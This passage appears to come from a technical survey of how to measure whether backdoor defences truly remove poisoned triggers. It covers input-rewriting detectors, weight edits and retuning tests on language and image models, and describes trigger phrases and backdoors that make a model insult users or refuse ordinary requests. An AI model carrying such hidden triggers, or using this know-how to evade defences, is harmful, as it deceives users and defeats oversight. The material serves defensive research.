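Research on other kinds of model uses similar checks. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned language models, defines a stealthy backdoor partly by whether only the intended trigger activates it. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) saw almost no response when they replaced the trigger with a neutral identifier, and none when they gave triggered prompts to unpoisoned models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) pairs the trigger "Zenith protocol:" with the decoy "Nadir protocol:".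 This decoy is a hard negative, a near-copy that training teaches the model to ignore, so it doesn't test how the model would react to an unfamiliar phrase. The paper also extends the idea to repairs by removing random tokens from the weights.

### Why one control is not enough

Even words that express no opinion affect clean models differently. Before any poisoning, FLAN-T5-small labeled 9.32% of negative SST-2 test sentences positive with "Honestly" inserted, 14.04% with "Seriously" and 17.21% with "Xylophone". If "Xylophone" were the trigger and "Honestly" the only control, the two would differ by almost eight percentage points with no backdoor in the model. Raghuram and colleagues' clean fine-tuning narrowed the range to between 6.58% and 8.88%, but another model or dataset could have a wider one.

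A control can also activate a backdoor by accident. *Patronus* (2025) reports that a search for triggers in several backdoored models found some that the attacker had not intended, which training with several triggers may have created. If only one control produces an unexpectedly high response, it may be an unintended trigger, whereas high responses to most controls suggest that the classifier is sensitive to insertions in general.

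With several controls, a tester can rank the trigger's excess ASR against theirs. If the trigger were no different from k controls, it would rank highest with probability 1/(k + 1). Nineteen controls reduce that probability to 5%, and that many are easy to find when the controls are rare words or short sentences. Qi and colleagues' style attack used five styles, which leaves four controls and a probability of 20%. Their syntactic attack offers nineteen other templates, but the calculation assumes that the trigger is interchangeable with its controls, and a template chosen for its rarity is not.

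## Defences that rewrite or reject the input

Defences that delete suspicious words, paraphrase the text or refuse to classify it leave the backdoor in the model's weights, so a low attack success rate (ASR) is a result for the model and the defence combined. For these defences, "removal" can only mean removing the trigger from the input.

### Deleting words with ONION

ONION looks for words that make a sentence less fluent. As *MSDT* (2022) sets out the method, the language model GPT-2 gives the perplexity p₀ of the whole sentence and the perplexity pᵢ of the sentence without its i-th word. The word's suspicion score is

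> fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

and ONION deletes words that score above a threshold. In the dragon review, removing the stray "mn" should make the sentence much easier to predict, which gives "mn" a high score.

*MSDT* sets ONION's threshold between −100 and 0. At 0, ONION deletes only words whose removal lowers the sentence's perplexity. At −100, it also deletes words whose removal raises the perplexity by less than 100, and some of those may carry the opinion in a film review.

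The method has little to work with when the trigger is a whole sentence. According to *RAP* (2021), inserting a natural sentence hardly changes the perplexity. OpenBackdoor's measurements on SST-2 agree with this: the BadNet tokens raise the average perplexity by 413, whereas the AddSent sentence lowers it by 142. The benchmark's results for ONION on SST-2, in per cent, follow the same pattern:

| Trigger | ASR before | ASR with ONION | Oracle ASR | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy with ONION |
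|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100 | 20.50 | 12.28 | 91.21 | 86.71 |
| AddSent | 100 | 95.50 | 15.35 | 91.16 | 87.31 |
| SynBkd | 86.08 | 92.65 | 32.46 | 90.77 | 83.96 |
| StyleBkd | 77.30 | 82.55 | 29.02 | 90.34 | 84.24 |

For BadNet, the ASR is still eight points above that of the oracle, the model retrained without the poisoned examples. But ONION also lowers the clean accuracy of an unpoisoned model from 91.10% to 86.77%. If it lowers accuracy on triggered negative sentences by about as much, a model with no backdoor would have an ASR of 16 or 17% after ONION, and the backdoor would account for only about four of the eight points. The oracle never classified texts that had been through ONION, so this is only an estimate.

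ONION raises the ASR of the syntactic and style attacks by five to seven points. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the backdoor can't have become stronger. Perhaps it deleted negative words that had kept the labels of some of these sentences from flipping.

ONION still performs poorly on larger classifiers. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) tests it on large language models and reports that, on AG's News, the ASR after the defence is between 25.75% and 49.63% for CBA, an attack that combines several triggers. The ASR remains at 100% for the Sleeper attack and at 98.25% or more for the emotion-based attack Paraesthesia.

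### Paraphrasing and back-translation

A paraphrase might break up triggers that word deletion can't touch. Back-translation does this by sending the text through another language. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) writes it as

> x̃ = Trans(other language → English)( Trans(English → other language)(x) )

and the classifier sees only x̃. *Hidden Killer* paired back-translation with another paraphrase defence, SCPD, which rewrites each input to fit a common sentence template.

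In *P2P*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran both defences on classifiers built from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B. These results are for the syntactic trigger, written as ASR/clean accuracy in per cent. CR is a set of product reviews labelled positive or negative.

| Model and dataset | No defence | Back-translation | SCPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SST-2 | 99.78 / 95.83 | 37.50 / 83.64 | 96.27 / 93.35 |
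| Llama, CR | 98.63 / 91.35 | 60.96 / 81.87 | 96.58 / 92.77 |
| Qwen, CR | 98.97 / 93.81 | 66.10 / 81.74 | 97.26 / 93.29 |
| Llama, AG's News | 98.27 / 92.20 | 16.53 / 84.20 | 78.67 / 90.40 |
| Qwen, AG's News | 97.60 / 92.50 | 5.47 / 83.60 | 85.07 / 91.20 |

Back-translation weakens the attack but lowers clean accuracy by 8 to 12 points. On SST-2, Llama's error rate on ordinary sentences rises from about 4% to 16%. Some of the remaining 37.50% attack success rate must therefore come from sentences that the translation garbled or that the attacker's paraphrase had already damaged.

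The closest available reference is the 32.46% for OpenBackdoor's BERT oracle, but the comparison only makes sense if both papers used the same target label. Zhao and colleagues list "negative" as their target for SST-2, but their ASRs, like OpenBackdoor's, are consistent with testing on 912 negative sentences, and a plot of the model's confidence shows "positive" as the target. The target was therefore probably "positive" in both papers. The comparison is still imperfect because the oracle is a weaker model and its sentences had not been translated. The product review results are easier to interpret because the ASR is above 60%, far higher than the roughly 18% expected from ordinary errors, so the backdoor probably still worked on many translated reviews.

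SCPD hardly affects the attack it should suit best. It does change the texts, since it lowers the BadNet ASR on SST-2 from 100% to 28.84% for Llama, but the rewriting may often have left the attacker's clause structure in place. That is more likely than Llama having learned to react to machine paraphrases in general, whatever their template. SCPD rewrites ordinary inputs too, so a model like that would call most rewritten negative sentences positive, and its clean accuracy would be close to 50% instead of the 93.35% observed.

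Whether a paraphrase removes a trigger also depends on what the model has learned. ProAttack uses the wording of an instruction as its trigger. After back-translation on SST-2, its attack success rate was 11.29% for Qwen and 95.50% for Llama. If both models received the same translations, they must have associated the target label with different parts of the trigger, only some of which survived back-translation.

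### Rewriting with a language model

Newer rewriting defences are designed to cover more kinds of attack. *Reformulation is All You Need* (2025) proposes reformulating the input as a single defence against both backdoors and adversarial examples, without changing the classifier.

In *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026), a language model rewrites training data for another language model. The prompt tells it that an attacker has added harmful content to the query and instructs it to "rephrase the query, removing any malicious intent". This is reasonable for cleaning instruction data, but the same prompt would ruin a toxicity classifier's input by turning hateful comments into polite ones. A classifier that labelled the rewritten comments correctly would call them harmless. If "harmless" were the attacker's target label, the ASR would rise even if the classifier had no backdoor.

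A milder prompt could still soften a bad review. In the study by You and colleagues, GPT-3.5 kept the label of nearly every sentence, but their prompt specified which sentiment to write. A defender can't specify the sentiment, because the classifier is supposed to predict it.

### Rejecting inputs with STRIP and RAP

Detectors score each text and refuse to classify those that look poisoned. STRIP makes N copies of a text, replaces random words in each, and averages the entropy of the model's predictions:

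> H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σ_c pₙ(c) log pₙ(c)

Here pₙ(c) is the probability the model assigns to label c for copy n. Predictions should vary across copies of ordinary text, giving a high H, whereas a trigger should hold the prediction at the target label and keep H low. *RAP* points out a weakness in STRIP, which is that it may replace the trigger too. If STRIP replaces each word with a probability of k%, a one-word trigger disappears from about k% of the copies.

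RAP instead adds one special word to the text. According to *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022), the method constructs this word to sharply lower the model's output probability on clean text but not on text with a trigger, so a small drop suggests a trigger is present. That paper uses "cf" as the special word, which would be a bad choice against OpenBackdoor's BadNet attack because "cf" is one of that attack's triggers.

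A detector makes two kinds of error. Its false acceptance rate is the share of triggered texts that it lets through, and its false rejection rate is the share of clean texts that it refuses. Cui and colleagues count a rejected triggered text as a failed attack and a rejected clean text as a wrong prediction. Some of their results for RAP, in per cent, show how much depends on this scoring:

| Dataset and trigger | ASR before | ASR with RAP | Oracle ASR | Triggered texts accepted | Clean texts rejected | Clean accuracy |
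|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News, AddSent | 100 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 1 | 75 | 23.95 |
| SST-2, AddSent | 100 | 45.94 | 15.35 | 46 | 27 | 65.79 |
| SST-2, BadNet | 100 | 91.01 | 12.28 | 91 | 3 | 88.69 |
| SST-2, SynBkd | 86.08 | 31.58 | 32.46 | 97 | 3 | 88.74 |
| HSOL, SynBkd | 98.23 | 3.38 | 7.72 | 54 | 34 | 60.28 |

For AddSent on AG's News, RAP's ASR of 0.86% is almost the same as the oracle's, but clean accuracy fell to 23.95% because RAP rejected three quarters of the clean stories. The classifier itself still worked well, labelling roughly 96% of the accepted clean stories correctly. RAP accepted only about 1% of the triggered stories, but most of those received the target label, so the backdoor still worked too.

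The accepted quarter may consist largely of a single topic. Clean stories on the other three topics already have a target-label probability near zero, so the special word can't lower it much further. If the benchmark's score tracks that probability, all of these stories would look poisoned. This would also explain why clean accuracy on HSOL, which has two labels, falls to about half for three of the four triggers.

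For the syntactic attack on SST-2, RAP's ASR of 31.58% conflicts with its detection figures. That ASR would indicate another full repair, since the oracle's is 32.46%, but RAP accepted 97% of the triggered sentences and did not alter the model, which had given the target label to 86.08% of them. Even if all the rejected sentences had been successful attacks, the ASR would still be about 83%. The clean accuracy of 88.74% fits a detector that rejects very little, so the 31.58% is probably the mistaken number.

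The HSOL row has the same problem. With 54% of the triggered texts accepted, the ASR should be above 50%, but the benchmark gives 3.38%. The ASRs for the other ten combinations of trigger and dataset are consistent with their detection rates, so the error seems limited to the syntactic attack. The figures for unpoisoned models are also inconsistent. On AG's News, the benchmark lists RAP as rejecting 85% of clean stories, which would cap clean accuracy at 15%, but the reported accuracy is 24.21%.

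Across the benchmark's three datasets, STRIP rejects at most 7% of triggered texts and at most 6% of clean ones. A fair comparison of detectors has to hold the false rejection rate fixed, as *RAP* does. With that rate fixed, RAP let through fewer triggered texts than STRIP or ONION in every sentiment test.

*BadActs* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) evaluates detectors without a threshold by measuring how often each gives a random triggered text a more suspicious score than a random clean one. Guessing would score 50%. Across four datasets and four triggers, STRIP averaged 51.89% and RAP 62.01%.

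### When triggered accuracy adds information

An operator may also want to know whether a triggered text gets the right answer after the defence. Triggered accuracy measures this. With B as the set of non-target texts and g(x) as the text with the trigger added, it is

> triggered accuracy = (number of texts in B with M(g(x)) = y) / (number of texts in B)

A text in B gets its correct label, the target label, some other wrong label, or no label because the defence rejects it:

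> triggered accuracy + ASR + share with another wrong label + share rejected = 1

In a two-label task without rejection, this reduces to triggered accuracy = 1 − ASR, so reporting both adds no information, though it can expose a misprint. For the syntactic trigger on SST-2, Yi and colleagues report 51.21% for both measures, which is impossible because the two must sum to 100%. The average ASR in their table is correct only if that row's ASR is 48.79%.

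With four labels the measure becomes useful. Take 100 triggered sports stories, with "World" as the target label, and three invented defences:

| Defence | Sports | World | Another topic | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 96 | 1 | 0 |
| Careful paraphrase | 90 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Garbled paraphrase | 45 | 4 | 51 | 0 |
| Strict detector | 2 | 4 | 0 | 94 |

Each defence lowers the attack success rate (ASR) to 4%. Triggered accuracy is 90% for the careful paraphrase, 45% for the garbled one and 2% for the detector. An operator may be happy to reject attacks, so low triggered accuracy isn't always a failure, but it means these texts need some other treatment.

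Like the ASR, triggered accuracy relies on the original label, so it too needs the score of a clean-trained model beside it.

### How BadActs uses the measure

Yi and colleagues report triggered accuracy under the name "poison accuracy", together with the score of clean-trained models on the same kinds of triggered text. Their defence, BadActs, cleans the model's internal response to a text and leaves the words alone:

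1. On a small clean dataset, it records the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's activation, the number that the neuron outputs for a text.
2. For a new text, it counts the share of neurons whose activation lies within three standard deviations of the mean. Triggered texts should have a lower share.
3. It flags texts whose share is below a threshold, which the main experiments set so that 20% of clean texts are flagged.
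4. For each flagged text, it clips every activation to a range learned from clean data and lets the model classify the result. The ranges are as narrow as possible without costing more than a few points of clean accuracy.

A false alarm does little harm because flagged texts still get an answer. Over 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, BadActs averages 93.10% accuracy on clean texts and 73.71% on triggered texts, compared with 24.40% on triggered texts for ONION. Models trained on clean data average 85.10% on triggered texts, about 11 points higher than BadActs.

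That shortfall varies a lot. These are some of the individual results, in per cent, with the misprinted ASR corrected:

| Dataset and trigger | ASR with BadActs | Triggered accuracy with BadActs | Triggered accuracy, clean-trained | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, syntax | 48.79 | 51.21 | 81.80 | 30.59 |
| HSOL, syntax | 46.34 | 53.66 | 60.34 | 6.68 |
| AG's News, syntax | 11.84 | 72.51 | 77.33 | 4.82 |
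| AG's News, rare word | 7.89 | 86.51 | 94.16 | 7.65 |

The syntactic trigger has nearly the same ASR on SST-2 and HSOL. On SST-2 the shortfall is 31 points, so much of the backdoor still works after the defence, while on HSOL a clean-trained model does almost as badly as the defended one. On AG's News, BadActs appears to handle the rare-word trigger better than the syntactic one when judged by ASR, but the order reverses when judged by the shortfall, because most of the errors on news stories with the syntactic trigger would happen even without a backdoor.

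On HSOL, a clean-trained model in *BadActs* gives the target label to 39.66% of the syntactic rewrites, compared with 7.72% for OpenBackdoor's oracle. The figures may differ because the rewrites or the target labels differ. With the oracle's figure as the baseline, BadActs would seem to leave almost 39 points of the attack in place, instead of the 7 points left under its own baseline.

### P2P and the measures in newer papers

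Zhao and colleagues' defence, P2P, trains a harmless backdoor into the model to override the malicious one. It adds a known phrase to 20 to 30% of the training texts and gives those texts new labels, so a four-topic task has eight labels. At test time, P2P adds the phrase to every input to steer the model towards the new labels. Scoring treats the old and new versions of a label as the same answer, so an attack still counts as successful if the model outputs the new version of the target label.

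Zhao and colleagues report clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) but not triggered accuracy. For the syntactic trigger on AG's News, P2P lowers the ASR to 0% on both models, with clean accuracy of 90.60% and 91.20%. Because the dataset has four topics, a 0% ASR doesn't show how many triggered stories received the right label. The defended models may classify text with unusual grammar correctly, or they may avoid the target label, "World", whenever a text looks odd.

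P2P also depends on adding the phrase, which Zhao and colleagues list as a limitation. Their main results are all for models given the phrase, so they don't show whether the malicious backdoor would return without it.

Triggered accuracy would also directly test BadLLM-TG's retraining, at least on AG's News, but Zhang and colleagues present an average reduction of 76.2% in attack success rate as their main result.

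### A control for defences that change the input

BadActs' clean-trained models provide a baseline for the damage done by the trigger, but not for damage done by the defence. Measuring both takes a clean-trained model that works behind the same defence:

1. Run the clean-trained model on ordinary test texts with and without the defence. The loss of accuracy is the harm to ordinary text. OpenBackdoor includes this comparison, and ONION costs an unpoisoned model 4.3 points on SST-2, 7.4 on HSOL and 5.0 on AG's News.
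2. Add the trigger to the non-target texts, pass them through the defence once and save the results. Give the same saved texts to the poisoned model and the clean-trained model. Writing D for the defence, the excess is

> excess ASR = ASR of the poisoned model on D(g(x)) − ASR of the clean-trained model on D(g(x))

3. Ask annotators to label a sample of the triggered texts before and after the defence, using the procedure for a label-verified set. A text that loses its label only in the second version was damaged by the defence.

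Semantic damage could explain why ONION raised the ASR of the syntactic attack on SST-2. If the clean-trained model's ASR rose by a similar amount on the same texts, the deletions probably destroyed evidence that the reviews were negative. If it didn't rise, the deletions may have made the trigger more prominent to the poisoned model.

Human evaluations in *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) did not match the automated metrics used in earlier work on backdoors, which is another reason to rely on annotators here.

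STRIP, RAP and BadActs compute their scores from the model's own predictions or activations, so the tester should set up each detector again for the clean-trained model and choose a threshold that rejects or flags the same share of clean texts as before. If the detector then catches most biblical sentences even though the model has no backdoor, it is reacting to unusual style. Such a detector may still block a style attack, but it will also block texts from honest users who write that way.

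## Defences that edit or retrain the weights

A defence that prunes, edits or retrains a model repairs the weights themselves, so nobody has to clean the inputs afterwards. The attack success rate (ASR) may then be low only because the repair weakened the whole model, including part of the backdoor, or because it suppressed the backdoor but left enough of it in the weights for a little further training to restore it. Sham edits help detect general weakening, and retuning tests help detect a suppressed backdoor.

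### Sham edits

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* compares a targeted repair with a random one. SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" Many prompts also suggest an answer, and the model learns to give the correct one even when the suggestion is wrong. But 12.5% of the training prompts begin with a trigger phrase such as "Zenith protocol:", and on these the model learns to agree with the suggestion. The ASR is the share of 96 triggered test prompts on which the model follows a wrong suggestion.

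The repair starts by comparing the suspect weights with those of clean models built from the same base. It picks the token whose processing has changed most unusually, then projects that token out of the weight matrices in the first six layers. If x is the vector that represents the token, a projection of this kind has the standard form

> W′ = W − (W x xᵀ) / (xᵀ x)

so that W′x = 0. The edited matrix no longer responds to x, but treats any vector at right angles to x as before.

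A repaired model passes if it meets four conditions:

- its ASR is below 0.10;
- its clean accuracy, measured on 96 untriggered prompts, is within five points of the original;
- its "bare" accuracy is within five points too (the paper does not define the term, but it probably means questions with no suggested answer);
- its perplexity is within 5% of the original, which guards against damage to its general command of language.

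These are the averages over 17 backdoored models, with standard deviations for the ASR:

| Repair | ASR | Clean accuracy | Bare accuracy | Perplexity | Models passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 25.31 | – |
| Trigger-token edit | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 25.59 | 14 |
| Random-token edit | 0.65 ± 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 31.19 | 0 |
| Subtracting a "sycophancy vector" | 0.03 ± 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 25.40 | 0 |
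| Ordinary fine-tuning, one epoch | 0.99 ± 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 25.36 | 0 |

The random-token edit is a control that performs the same operation on the same layers as the trigger-token edit but targets a token unrelated to the trigger. Any projection in the early layers disturbs how the model processes its prompt, and that disturbance alone might break the link between trigger and response. The random-token edit lowered the ASR by 35 points on average, so a repair that achieved only that much would not be evidence that the backdoor had been found. The trigger-token edit lowered the ASR by 86 points, 51 more than the control.

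The sham edit did more general damage than the trigger-token edit, raising perplexity by 23% compared with 1%, but removed less of the backdoor. This strengthens the case that the trigger-token edit is specific. But the result also depends on which random token the tester draws. In a later experiment, a sham edit with a different token raised perplexity by only 3.6%, and in a separate test on three of the models, projecting out two random tokens had no effect on the backdoor. Several sham edits are therefore more informative than one, as with control triggers in the input.

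### What the spread hides

The trigger-token edit repaired 14 of the 17 models, partly worked on one and failed completely on two, so its mean ASR of 0.14 (standard deviation 0.32) is not typical of any of them. These counts follow from the paper's breakdown by trigger. The three models with the trigger "Vortex mode:" have a mean ASR of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.47, which is only possible if two are at about 0 and one is at about 1. By the same reasoning, four of the five "Zenith protocol:" models are at about 0 and the fifth is at about 1. One model with a different trigger is left at about a third.

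The two complete failures probably happened because the method picked the wrong token. For one "Vortex mode:" model it chose "phase", a word from a harmless decoy phrase, and for one "Zenith protocol:" model it chose "capital". Removing "capital" badly damaged the second model, which answers questions about capitals. The published mean and spread imply that one model in this group, almost certainly this one, fell to about 3% clean accuracy while its backdoor kept working. Severe damage to a model therefore doesn't necessarily weaken its backdoor.

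The random-token edit's spread of 0.29 means that some models lost much more of their backdoor than others by accident. With only one repaired model and one sham, the sham might look like a partial repair, or the repair like a failure. Both edits need to be tested on several models, and the individual results are more useful than the mean.

Subtracting the "sycophancy vector" gives the lowest ASR in the table, but no tester should accept this repair, because it also lowers clean accuracy by 20 points. The vector is a change in the weights associated with agreeing with the user, whether or not the trigger is present. Subtracting it makes the model less willing to agree in general, so the backdoor has no agreeing behaviour to activate. The equivalent in a text classifier is a repair that makes the model avoid the target label.

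Ordinary fine-tuning, by contrast, preserves accuracy and perplexity almost perfectly, but it also preserves the backdoor. The training data contain no triggers, so training doesn't penalise the model's reaction to them.

The paper also compares the edit with deleting the recovered token from each prompt. Over six models, the mean ASR was 0.10 with the edit and 0.05 with deletion, and clean accuracy was 0.86 and 0.88 respectively. Most of the benefit evidently comes from knowing the trigger. The edit's remaining advantage is that it stays in the weights when someone passes the model on.

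All of this comes from one synthetic task and models with fewer than half a billion parameters, but shams are easy to adapt to classifiers. For pruning, the sham removes the same number of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers. For a defence that trains the model on triggered texts with correct labels, the sham trains it on texts with a control trigger instead. It helps to adjust the sham's strength until it lowers clean accuracy about as much as the real repair does, because otherwise a difference in ASR may only reflect a difference in damage.

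### Target behaviour without the trigger

The edit to the capital-city models blocks part of what a layer reads. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, block part of what it writes. They work with Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, language models that answer in free text, and assume that the defender already knows the trigger. They average the model's internal activations over triggered and ordinary responses, and the difference between the two averages, after some adjustment, gives a "backdoor direction" b of length 1. The simplest edit is then

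> W′ = W − b bᵀ W

which stops the layer from writing anything along b. The trouble is that b overlaps with the directions a model uses to refuse harmful requests. In one test the simple edit increased harmful responses by 14 points. Their method, NEEDLE, changes the edit so that it leaves four refusal directions intact, and the increase shrinks to about six points.

Kim and colleagues report two measures that papers on classifiers rarely include. The accidental trigger rate is the percentage of untriggered prompts that produce the attacker's response. The other measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the probabilities P that the backdoored model gives to possible next tokens with the probabilities Q from the repaired model:

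> KL(P, Q) = Σᵥ P(v) log [ P(v) / Q(v) ]

They average it over the tokens of responses to clean prompts. It is zero if the repair changed nothing and grows as the predictions move apart. The results for Gemma, averaged over six attacks, are:

| Defence | ASR (%) | Accidental trigger rate (%) | KL | Loss on capability tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.50 | 1.25 | – | – |
| NEEDLE | 1.67 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.48 |
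| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.25 | 0.75 | 0.54 | −0.77 |
| CROW | 5.00 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 14.80 |

CROW fine-tunes the model while encouraging successive layers to have similar activations. Its ASR is low, but the model loses almost 15% of its measured ability, so some of the fall in ASR may come from general weakening. Detecting this loss requires an accuracy test, because KL divergence measures only how much the predictions changed. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the predictions nearly as much as CROW does, but slightly improves the model's test scores.

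The accidental trigger rate is most useful when compared with the ASR for the same attack. One backdoor makes the model reply "You are stupid!" After NEEDLE, Gemma gives this reply to 3% of prompts with a rare-word trigger and 3% without one, so the trigger no longer makes a difference. Another backdoor makes the model refuse ordinary requests. With one of its two triggers, Qwen's ASR after NEEDLE is 15.5%, compared with an accidental rate of 0.5%, so a good part of that backdoor still works. Kim and colleagues attribute this to their own safeguard, since a method that preserves refusals will tend to preserve a backdoor whose effect is a refusal.

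The poisoned training probably explains most of the 3% rate, since a model without a backdoor would hardly ever produce that insult and at least one other defence brought the rate to zero. The reported rates move in steps of half a percentage point, which fits a test of 200 prompts, so 3% would be six replies. To find out how often the target behaviour occurs naturally, a tester has to run the same untriggered prompts on a clean-trained model.

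That natural rate depends on what the attacker wants the model to produce. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies models that fill in many words of an answer at once. Its repair finds the trigger, then trains a copy of the model to match the original's answers to 512 clean prompts. This lowers the mean ASR from 95% to 1%. The attacks it considers include producing a malicious command and mentioning a particular brand. A model without a backdoor would almost never write the command, but it might well name the brand when someone asks what to buy. An ASR of 1% could therefore be a remnant of the backdoor for the command but below the normal rate for the brand.

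Text classifiers are more like the brand example, because the target label is always a normal answer to some inputs. For a classifier, target behaviour without the trigger means the share of untriggered non-target texts that get the target label. A rise after the repair suggests the model is now biased towards that label, or that the backdoor has begun to activate on ordinary text. As with the ASR, a fall may only mean that the model has become biased against the label. The rate supplements the baseline ASR.

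The same KL divergence can be used for classifiers, computed over labels instead of tokens. Suppose a repair changes the probabilities for a negative review from 90% negative and 10% positive to 60% and 40%. The predicted label and the accuracy stay the same, but the KL divergence is 0.23, and the review is much closer to being misclassified.

Although perplexity has no counterpart in a model that outputs only labels, the overlap with refusal probably does. If a backdoor's target label is "positive", the direction that carries the backdoor may well overlap with the direction for genuine praise. Removing the backdoor's direction could then make the classifier worse at recognising good reviews.

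### The retuning test

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested whether repaired models relearn their backdoor faster than a clean-trained model learns it for the first time. In their main experiment, image classifiers with the ResNet-18 architecture learn from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with 5% of the 50,000 training images poisoned. After a defence has brought the ASR down, the retuning test goes as follows:

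1. Take 1,000 training images, nearly all of them clean.
2. Include a handful of poisoned ones: five for BadNet, here a small corner patch; one for Blended, which mixes faint noise into the whole image; or ten for SSBA, whose trigger differs from image to image.
3. Train the repaired model on this set for five epochs, meaning five passes through the data.
4. Do exactly the same to a clean-trained model and compare the two ASRs.

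These are some of the ASRs before and after retuning, in per cent, averaged over three runs:

| Model | BadNet | Blended | SSBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-trained | 0.57 → 0.20 | 0.90 → 8.12 | 0.61 → 1.26 |
| ANP (pruning) | 4.24 → 100 | 0.30 → 54.93 | 0.44 → 82.74 |
| FST (fine-tuning) | 0.78 → 100 | 0.81 → 99.87 | 0.63 → 85.53 |
| BTI (reconstructs the trigger) | 1.08 → 100 | 0.00 → 99.80 | 2.46 → 68.57 |
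| Exact purification | 0.94 → 1.08 | 3.37 → 4.93 | 0.53 → 2.47 |
| PAM | 1.14 → 3.90 | 1.67 → 2.69 | 1.24 → 3.31 |

Excess ASR would have missed the inactive backdoor that remained in the BadNet model after FST. The model's ASR was only 0.21 points above that of the clean-trained model, but five poisoned images brought it back to 100%. The same five images had no such effect on the clean-trained model, so most of what the BadNet model had learned about the trigger must still have been in its weights.

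The number of poisoned examples has to be small. Min and colleagues warn that ten BadNet images instead of five would raise the clean-trained model's ASR considerably, and the test would then no longer separate relearning from learning. Even a single Blended image takes the clean-trained model to 8.12%. The relevant figure is therefore

> retuning excess = ASR of the repaired model after retuning − ASR of the clean-trained model after the same retuning

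They describe the rapid return of the backdoor as common to all the existing defences they tested, but some of their detailed results are more favourable, and a defence that fails the test on one architecture or attack may pass it on another. With I-BAU, another fine-tuning defence, BadNet's ASR returned to 100% on ResNet-18 but only to 17.94% on the larger ResNet-50, where the clean-trained model reached 4.10%. In an experiment with 1% poisoning, the ANP model had an ASR of 0.82% after retuning with Blended, below the clean-trained model's 2.77%, so the pruning left no sign of a backdoor.

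### Why some repairs resist retuning

Exact purification fine-tunes the model on images that carry the real trigger and their correct labels. It requires full knowledge of the trigger, so it serves as an ideal, much as the oracle does for filtering. To see why it lasts, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored model, W₀, with those of the repaired one, W₁:

> W(t) = (1 − t) W₀ + t W₁

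With most defences, the attack success rate (ASR) rose above 20% once more than half of the mixture came from the backdoored model. With exact purification, it stayed at 2% or less until the backdoored model's share passed about 80%. The ordinary defences apparently stop soon after the ASR falls, when the model is still close to one in which the backdoor works.

Their own defence, PAM, moves the weights further from the backdoored model. At each step it temporarily shifts the current weights a distance ρ towards the backdoored model, computes a correction for the errors there, and applies it to the weights from before the shift. It trains on reconstructed triggers, since a defender would not have the real one. For the Blended attack, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the ASR after retuning from 33.29% to 2.69%. Clean accuracy before retuning fell slightly, from 94.03% to 93.34%.

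Resistance to retuning is an excellent result for someone who deploys the model, but it doesn't show that every trace of the backdoor has gone. Exact purification trains the model to give triggered images their correct labels, so the model may have learned to actively disregard the trigger. That would explain why, for Blended, both exact purification and PAM end up below the clean-trained model, which was never trained on the trigger and so never learned to disregard it.

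Fast relearning is also ambiguous evidence of a surviving backdoor, because a repair might leave a model unusually easy to train, so that it learns any trigger quickly. Retuning the repaired model with a control trigger would test this. If it learns the control as fast as the original trigger, its speed is little evidence that the backdoor survived.

Looking for traces in the weights cannot yet replace the retuning test. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, one model that had lost its backdoor still had a trigger token at the top of the method's ranking. Conversely, resetting all the weights that the method reads to their original values left the ASR at 0.97. The backdoor seems to be spread redundantly over the early layers, and removing it from three models required resetting the first 7, 9 and 15 layers, respectively.

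*Low-ASR Backdoors* reports that, even without retuning, image classifiers can stay measurably biased towards the attacker's label on triggered inputs, although few of those inputs receive that label.

### Retuning text classifiers

Min and colleagues ran all their experiments on images and left language models to future work, so their figures don't show how many poisoned examples a text classifier needs. The clean tuning on IMDB described earlier is a different test because it used no poisoned examples.

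Someone adapting the test to BERT would first have to find the right number of examples on clean-trained models. One way is to retune the clean-trained and the repaired model with one, two, five, ten and twenty poisoned texts and plot each model's ASR against that number. If a backdoor survives, the repaired model's curve should rise earlier. It would be best to choose the number on some clean-trained models and take the reference from others, because otherwise the tester might choose a number at which one model happens to learn slowly.

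A trigger that rewrites the text can turn a negative review into a positive one. The label "positive" is then correct, so training on that review teaches the model nothing about a backdoor. With only five poisoned texts, two such reviews would make the test much weaker. The texts used for retuning and for measuring the result should therefore come from a label-verified set. Clean-trained models also start from a much higher ASR on these triggers than the image models did, so the ASR before retuning is needed too.

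### Why a repair works on one backdoor and fails on another

Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, compared defences on large language models with dirty-label and clean-label backdoors. These are their ASRs for Llama-3.1-8B on SST-2, in per cent:

| Defence | Dirty-label, rare word | Dirty-label, style | Clean-label, rare word | Clean-label, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
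| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92.1 |
| BEEAR | 10.5 | 18.6 | 93.6 | 94.1 |
| CROW | 11.8 | 17.5 | 94.2 | 93.6 |
| RepGuard | 95.1 | 97.2 | 24.8 | 35.8 |
| DeCE | 59.4 | 65.1 | 64.5 | 69.0 |

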